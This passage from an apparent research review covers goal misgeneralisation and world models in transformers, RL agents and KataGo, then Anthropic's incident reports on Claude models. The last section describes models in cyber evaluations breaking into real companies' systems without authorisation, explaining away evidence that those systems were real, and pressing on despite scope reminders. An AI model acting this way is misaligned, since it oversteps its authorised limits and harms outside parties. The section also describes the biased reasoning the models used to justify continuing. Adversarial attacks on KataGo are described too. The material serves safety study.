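On the networks trained on shortest paths, the two teams' results point the same way. Beckmann and colleagues applied their measurements to all three.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly for a given move | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
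| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The shortest-path networks have a working sense of direction but only weak traces of a map. This fits their behaviour, since a sense of direction is much more useful on familiar routes than after a forced turn into an unfamiliar street. It also explains why their high scores on ordinary tests were misleading. Vafa and colleagues had trained a probe that read the current intersection from the shortest-path network with 91% accuracy. In a separate experiment, Beckmann and colleagues also built an accurate probe for this network, but the probe's directions had little influence on the network's moves. Editing its activations along those directions changed the next move as intended in only about a fifth of trials.

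Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in a much smaller world. They trained transformers on 4-by-4 grids whose squares had new names in every example. One network predicted the next step of random walks, while another received a tour of all 16 squares and had to give the shortest path between two of them.

The researchers then erased the record of past directions at different layers. When they erased it at layer 8 or later, the random-walk network could still complete long loops perfectly, so by then it had computed a position that no longer depended on those directions. The shortest-path network depended on them throughout its 12 layers. On 5-by-5 grids, the random-walk network predicted legal next steps 98.3% of the time, while the shortest-path network found the shortest path from edge to edge in 3.6% of cases. These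 tasks are not equally hard, so the size of the gap means little.

They also trained the shortest-path network further on random walks instead of the tours. Its average score on 5-by-5 grids rose to 42.2%, but it still depended on the past directions at every layer. Exploratory data can therefore improve a network's behaviour without replacing the method it learned first.

The training objective can also affect how well a network tracks its position. A transformer can look up any earlier symbol, so it doesn't have to maintain a compact summary of where it is. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second training task, in which a small helper network must predict the main network's next internal state from the current one and the next symbol. They prove that if training fully succeeds at both tasks, each internal state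 contains everything from the past that is useful for predicting the future.

Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller taxi networks trained on the same random walks for the same length of time, one with this extra task and one without. They could read the next intersection correctly from the network with the extra task for 94.8% of moves, compared with 81.9% for the other. Its position slipped to a wrong intersection in 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56%. Detour success hardly changed, at 78.5% with the task and 77.5% without.

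Both did better on detours than the large random-walk network, which scored 63.1%, although all three maps were about equally good. The two better networks were trained for six passes over the data and the large network for only one, so longer training may explain the difference. Either way, the quality of a network's map did not determine how reliably it handled detours.

### Accurate orbits and strange forces

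Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by describing its orbit as an ellipse, without knowing the underlying law. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. To find out how the network made such accurate predictions, they used an inductive bias probe, which tests what a network learns from a few new examples rather than reading its activations. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the examples. A network that has learned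 the right world model should prefer rules based on that model.

In a simple example from the paper, a walker starts at position 1 on a line with five positions. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 different labellings, starting from the original network each time. If the network uses position as its world model, each copy should predict the same label for both sequences. Sequences that end at different positions should often receive different labels.

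This gives two scores, one for treating the same state alike and one for telling different states apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although its next moves were always legal. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games was no better than an untrained one with random weights at treating identical boards alike (0.70 compared with 0.71), and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

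For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planets and sun. The researchers trained copies of the network on quantities calculated from this state. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Next, the researchers trained the network to predict gravitational force directly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find a formula that fit the network's predictions, the researchers ran a search program on five samples of solar systems, and it returned a different formula for each. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every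 time.

A formula search returns a formula even when no simple law exists, so the strange formulas are probably not laws that the network applies. But they show that its force predictions did not follow one consistent rule. The taxi results also suggest that a network may fail the inductive bias probe even though it holds useful information, because a short period of new training may not bring that information into use. That failure is still the one that matters to someone who wants to adapt the network to a new task.

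Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation in Othello. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves. The network seems to have grouped boards by their legal next moves, which is all that next-move prediction requires. The taxi network groups intersections in much the same way, but it also distinguishes between intersections within a group. In that network, the grouping appears first during training and later limits the effect of errors, so a network that has such a grouping may also contain a more detailed representation.

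### Changing what the orbit network learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the training design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word instead of a number. At the start of training, the network treats neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. Force depends on distance, and the network cannot calculate distance reliably without a good map of space.

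Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found such a map only in rough form. The direction that best matched a coordinate had an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of extra data slowed at larger scales, so using fewer bins helped more.

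The other solution is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. This removes the need to learn a map, but small errors build up as the network feeds its predictions back in, and the simulated planet may crash into the sun or fly away. Vafa and colleagues had tried numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of data they tried.

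These changes improved the predictions, but the network still did not learn Newton's law. Its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (R² of about 0.9). It seemed to fit an ellipse to the 100 positions available to it and then continue the curve, much as Kepler would have done.

The change that reversed this was to let the network see only the last two positions. For a small time step h, Newton's laws give approximately

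next position = 2 · current position − previous position + h² · acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network only has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. As the number of positions increased from 2 to 100, the balance shifted steadily from the force-based solution to the ellipse-based one.

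| Change in training | Effect on the internal solution |
|---|---|
| Fewer bins, or coordinates as numbers | The network has a usable map of space |
| Noise added to past positions | Long predictions stay stable, and the network encodes ellipses |
| Only the last two positions visible | The network encodes forces |

Over 50 future steps, networks given more of the past made smaller errors than the network that encodes forces, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. A developer who chose between them by test score would therefore choose a network that encodes ellipses.

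The evidence for the label "Newtonian" is limited. It comes only from linear probes, without edits to test whether the network uses the forces. The task was also easier than the original one. With a single planet and a sun of constant mass, the force depended only on the planet's position, so the network did not have to learn how force varies with mass.

Liu and colleagues expect that a network which computes forces would cope much better with situations unlike its training, but they measured accuracy only on orbits like those in training. If the two networks work as the probes suggest, the better one should depend on what changes. If a passing object knocked a planet into a new orbit, most of the 100 visible positions would at first belong to the old ellipse. The curve-fitting network would probably predict wrongly for a while, whereas the force network would need only two positions from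 the new orbit. If the sun were instead twice as heavy as in training, the planet would still follow an ellipse, and the curve-fitting network might be able to continue it from 100 positions. The force network would apply the pull of the old sun, because the sun's mass can't be inferred from two positions.

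## Game-playing agents when the goal or the opponent changes

Unlike the orbit networks, which only made predictions, an agent also acts, and its actions affect what it encounters next. Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent may lose its skill and get stuck or move at random, which researchers call a capability failure. Or it may stay skilful but pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

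*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both failures. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order that changed from game to game, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept getting penalties. Its input included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop.

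An agent that stands still or wanders in this world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, but the agent that followed the bad partner ended far below zero. Very bad outcomes often take skill to reach, so a skilful agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues define an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally.

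### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. It used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward.

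The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Next, the team trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. A rough calculation shows how little extra reward an agent gets for seeking the coin. Suppose an agent that always runs to the end touches a randomly placed coin half the time (an invented figure). With 2% of such levels, it averages 9.9 points, while an agent that seeks the coin averages 10. That difference is enough to affect training, but a developer who compared the two averages would probably dismiss it.

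Scores from the changed levels can also overstate how far an agent has learned to seek coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment with an invisible coin, their agent's reward hardly changed, so it was probably touching coins by accident on its way to the end.

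An agent that always heads for the coin but dies in 41% of levels could have the same average. That agent needs more practice with obstacles, but the same practice would only make the agent that runs past coins better at doing so.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell such cases apart from an agent's path, τ. They compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some goal
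- p_dev(τ), the probability of the path if it came from a policy that pursues no goal

One test for goal misgeneralisation compares how probable an agent's behaviour is if it is pursuing a goal with how probable it is if it has no goal. The first probability is averaged over many possible goals, and the second over many possible policies. If the reward is low and the behaviour is more probable under the goal explanation, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the no-goal explanation, where lower means more likely. For an agent that got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the no-goal explanation. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds.

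### What the CoinRun agent had learned

"Reach the end" could still mean "keep moving right" or "go to the wall". To tell these apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "keep moving right".

The agent was trained together with a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

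*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, the agent was not choosing the end of the level over the coin.

The 2021 paper found similar failures in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent goes to the top right corner |
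| Maze with a yellow line | Reward for reaching the line | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent goes to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the second maze, neither choice is clearly wrong, because training never showed whether colour or shape mattered. Something other than the reward made the agent prefer colour.

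### KataGo and the circular group

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, a freely available program that plays Go far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Because its training opponents played as it did, KataGo in effect assumed that future opponents would too.

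Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, broke this assumption by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but had no access to its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely.

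The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This one lures KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounds and captures it. It also beat the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
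| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

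The weakness with ring-shaped groups is a narrow capability failure. KataGo still plays to win and plays well elsewhere on the board. Such groups are rare in ordinary games, so they hardly affect its average results, but an opponent who knows the weakness can produce them in every game.

### How the network judges a ring

In the lost games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. Wang and colleagues looked for the source of this error by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, a few channels (grids of activations with one number for each point on the board) differed sharply. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests where the error arises,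 but they did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation would change.

In a forum discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested how the program might misjudge ring-shaped groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, it could pass a running total from stone to stone. In a line of three stones with 2, 1 and 2 liberties, the total would be 2 at the first stone, 3 at the second and 5 at the third. This works for any group that branches like a tree. In a ring, though, the total can return to its starting point and keep growing. If the ring has 10 liberties, going round twice would give a count of 20, making the group look much safer than it is.

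In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether convolution explains the problem by training a Go program based on a vision transformer, in which attention can connect distant points directly. At 65,536 visits, the program lost 78% of games to an adversary the researchers had adapted to it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. They concluded that convolution is not the cause and that self-play remains a likely one.

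Self-play may not be the whole cause either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. In tests based on 24 of the adversary's games, the attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network, which had never trained by self-play, and 23.91% of the time against a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Architecture can make a difference, but these tests used existing games, not an adversary trained to beat the new network.

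### Retraining against the attack

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training started from ring positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved program. They also tried a stronger defence of their own, in which the adversary and the defender took turns improving over nine rounds.

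| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |

After the nine rounds, the defender beat the first eight adversaries, but the ninth still won often. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The successful attacks still used rings, but differed in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A human player would hardly notice these differences and would find the attack no harder to stop. The defences did increase the computation needed to develop new attacks, and stopping any one fixed attack took little computation.

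One new adversary, which did not use rings, got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board state stopped it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that the best move almost never depends on which version of this rule is in force, so the network had in effect learned that it could ignore the rule. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule decided the result.

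### A plan that fades on a large board

Few studies use an agent's internals to explain its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and then test the explanation by changing the network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) does this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible, and planning ahead helps.

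The agent is a recurrent network whose memory consists of channels, each with one number for every square of the level. The researchers found that some channels, which they call path channels, store a plan. Each path channel stands for a direction, and a high number at a square means the agent will push a box on that square in that direction.

Small filters, the "plan extension kernels" of the title, build the plan square by square. If a path channel indicates that a box will move right from one square, a filter raises the activation at the next square. Plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over.

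The network trained on 10-by-10 levels. On a 40-by-40 level, its activations faded before the plan had covered the distance. A calculation with invented figures shows why this fading would not matter in training. If 90% of the signal remains each time the plan extends by one square, 43% is left after 8 squares but less than 2% after 38. If 98% remains each time, 46% is left after 38 squares.

The researchers then adjusted the network's weights to strengthen the signal. The plan reached much further, and the agent solved the level. One solved level does not give a success rate, but it supports the diagnosis that the network could already plan such a route and that its signal was too weak to carry the plan that far. An observer who saw only the agent's failures on large levels might conclude that it could not plan. The taxi network's position signal similarly weakened on long rides.

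### Wrong maps and unused warnings

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses a similar question using GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model that writes out its reasoning. The model was given a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to narrow mazes. The researchers trained probes to read the model's map of the grid from its activations. Another probe estimated the distance to the goal with an average error of 3.16 steps before the model reasoned and 2.67 steps afterwards.

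Many moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probes recovered. This suggests that the model was often heading for the right goal with a faulty map, rather than pursuing the wrong goal. The recovered maps were also less accurate on larger grids, though some of that error may come from the probes. The researchers used the same probe for every grid size and note that this may have made it less accurate.

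Even an accurate internal signal may not affect behaviour. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. Probes could perfectly separate ordinary positions from impossible ones, which never occurred in training. The models still played ordinary legal moves from the impossible positions.

When an agent pursues the right goal only some of the time, the fault may be in only part of its network. A forum post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, studies a mouse that learned to find cheese in the top right 5-by-5 area of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. The post suggests that the error may come from a few channels in the network that do not work reliably in unfamiliar mazes.

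### Are these only gaps in the training data?

One could object that all these agents simply lacked the right training examples. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. KataGo's developer likewise says the network handles ring-shaped groups badly because they are rare in self-play and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them.

It is hard to know which examples are missing. The CoinRun levels already varied widely in layout, which taught the agents to run and jump well but did not help with the coin, whose position never changed. With rings, the developers knew which examples were missing and added them, but ring positions vary so much that each new adversary could find one that the added examples did not cover.

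An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains the information needed to learn the right one. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have been collecting apples. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, but an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in the short games. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

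A gap also does not determine what an agent will do, as the choice of the yellow gem shows. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore examines the order of training as well as its content to try to predict which goal an agent will pursue. It trains agents on more than 100 different sequences and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

Developers can also choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In the CoinRun calculation, the rare levels with a moved coin lowered the average reward by only 0.1 points. But when the agent runs past the coin in one of those levels, its regret there is the full 10 points, so a method that favors high-regret levels will select such levels often. The method still needs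 a level generator that sometimes moves the coin.

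## Language-model agents that are told false things about their environment

The CoinRun agents learned their assumption about the coin over thousands of training levels, but a language-model agent can get an assumption from a single sentence. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a search engine. It reads its instructions, then repeatedly writes out some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result, sometimes for thousands of steps. The instructions usually describe its situation, including what it can access and what it is allowed to use or change, and these descriptions can be wrong.

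Before release, Anthropic tests its Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes exercises in which the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually connected to the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

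The July account mainly blamed the misconfiguration. According to that account, the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, so they falsely believed the systems they reached were part of the exercise and acted on that belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, withdrew much of that explanation. It also added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

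### Three responses to the same false premise

Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its chain of thought, it described the website and its users as real but treated the company as part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

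Anthropic paused the transcript at various points during the attack and asked the model about its situation. The model answered that the company was real 89% of the time, and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

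They also used resampling, in which they cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edited what came before, and let the model continue from there many times. The table gives the share of continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system.

| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50% | 17% |
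| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already treated it as real. Its behaviour depended instead on the assumption that it had permission. Unprompted, the question of ownership or authorisation came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

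An internal research model, newer than Claude Mythos 5 but roughly as capable, reached the internet while looking for its target machine, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then attacked a system it believed was another contestant's target. When it later recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

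In July, Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign. But when the researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, 43% of runs would have stopped after 100 actions and 90% after 400. If instead a run that continues once is more likely to continue again, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

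The model's statements about whether its environment was real strongly affected its behavior. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, it backed off in every rerun. It backed off 14% of the time with a neutral opening, and never with a statement that the environment was simulated. It also never backed off when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

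The lack of a way to quit also seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the instructions offered a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model used the command within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

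### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of almost 1,900. About 40 actions later, it settled on a plan and noted in its chain of thought that the plan would harm outsiders, and would be unacceptable, if that internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered. When outside companies' security systems reacted to what it had done, it described them in its reasoning as scripted actors in the exercise.

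To test whether the model could have read the evidence correctly, the researchers showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of a real system. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

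This comparison is not enough to prove bias. The copies had not read the prompt, and someone told by a trusted source that everything is simulated should read an ambiguous clue differently. Realistic detail is also common in such exercises, as Anthropic pointed out in July. But enough contrary evidence should overturn even a strong starting belief. As an invented example, suppose the model had good reason to put the odds of a simulation at 99 to 1, and each new clue was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent clues, the odds would be 99 to 128, slightly in favour of reality. To stay confident for 1,900 actions, the model would have to consider almost every clue equally likely in a simulation and on the real internet.

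The change over time is harder to defend. Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it later fell to nearly zero, even though evidence that the systems were real had been growing. It then jumped to about 40% when the software compacted the transcript, replacing the older part with a summary. The jump suggests that the model's own accumulated text had been keeping it from changing its judgement.

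Other answers depended on factors unrelated to whether the internet is real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or reduced what it was doing.

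### Stronger evidence, same actions

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed its actions. The researchers tested this by resampling five turns from two points in the run: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, just before it committed to the plan. They added technical details to the preceding tool result that made the internet look either more real or more obviously simulated.

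At action 67, signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations whose reasoning mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At action 58, the model acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of continuations, with no significant difference between evidence conditions. One continuation described the site as looking real, or like a very complete simulation, and included the phrase "proceeding regardless".

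When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued along its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its view of what was real did affect its actions, but it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop, whereas a careful person would stop at a modest chance of attacking strangers.

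The model's own recent work could also outweigh an instruction. The original prompt had not said which systems were in scope, so the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

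### From "false belief" to "biased reasoning"

The September assessment attributes the incidents to tendencies towards biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way favours carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also says that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, given that they were based on what the models said they believed.

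On the false-belief account, the model acts on its conclusion about reality, so correcting the conclusion should correct the actions. On the other account, the pull towards finishing the task shapes both the actions and the reasons the model gives for them. The Mythos 5 experiments fit the second account better, except that a flat statement of fact still had a strong effect. The research model is a mixed case because its written conclusion controlled its actions but was itself biased. It had labelled 31% of what it found as signs of reality, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged the same items one at a time. In reruns of its tests, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

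Researchers could not have told these accounts apart by watching the original runs. The theorem by Bellot and colleagues shows that researchers can infer little about an agent's beliefs from its behaviour in one setting. Resampling helps because they can change one thing about the situation and see which actions change.

Anthropic also examined the models' activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in a paragraph of text, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, an autoencoder description suggested that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. With the template lens, Anthropic found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6%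 of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

These figures are weak evidence that the model's activations contained doubts it did not write down, and they can't show that it was lying. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes include false details, and the gap between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. Some descriptions mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the text. Neither analysis changed the activations to see whether the model's actions would change, so any doubt in them may not have affected what the model did. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own, and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

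Training may be part of the explanation. Many of the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning are simulations, so its models were often right to assume they were in one. Anthropic suggests that the models may fall back on this assumption whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or program was only a mock-up. But these episodes became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have steadily rewarded the excuse.

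When training the final version of Mythos 5, Anthropic had also left out some environments that teach models to accept failure, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company still has not traced the behavior to one root cause.

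### Why the models are hard to compare

The three models responded differently, but the incidents were not a controlled experiment. The models had different exercises and training, and two of the three incidents each consist of a single run. The research model's decision to stop shows how misleading one run can be.

Replaying the same transcript with different models is a fairer way to compare them, and in these replays the models' ranking depended on the situation. When the replay started after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, the newer Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. When it started after the research model had started on its neighbours' systems, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the much older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. These tests covered only one turn, and each model had to continue from a history that another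 model had written.

Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, with another model simulating the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as fake, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors.

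These tests are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is right. Some of the harmful actions may therefore come from an inference the model would not have made on the real internet. The model running the environment also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all the rates. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than any of the percentages alone.

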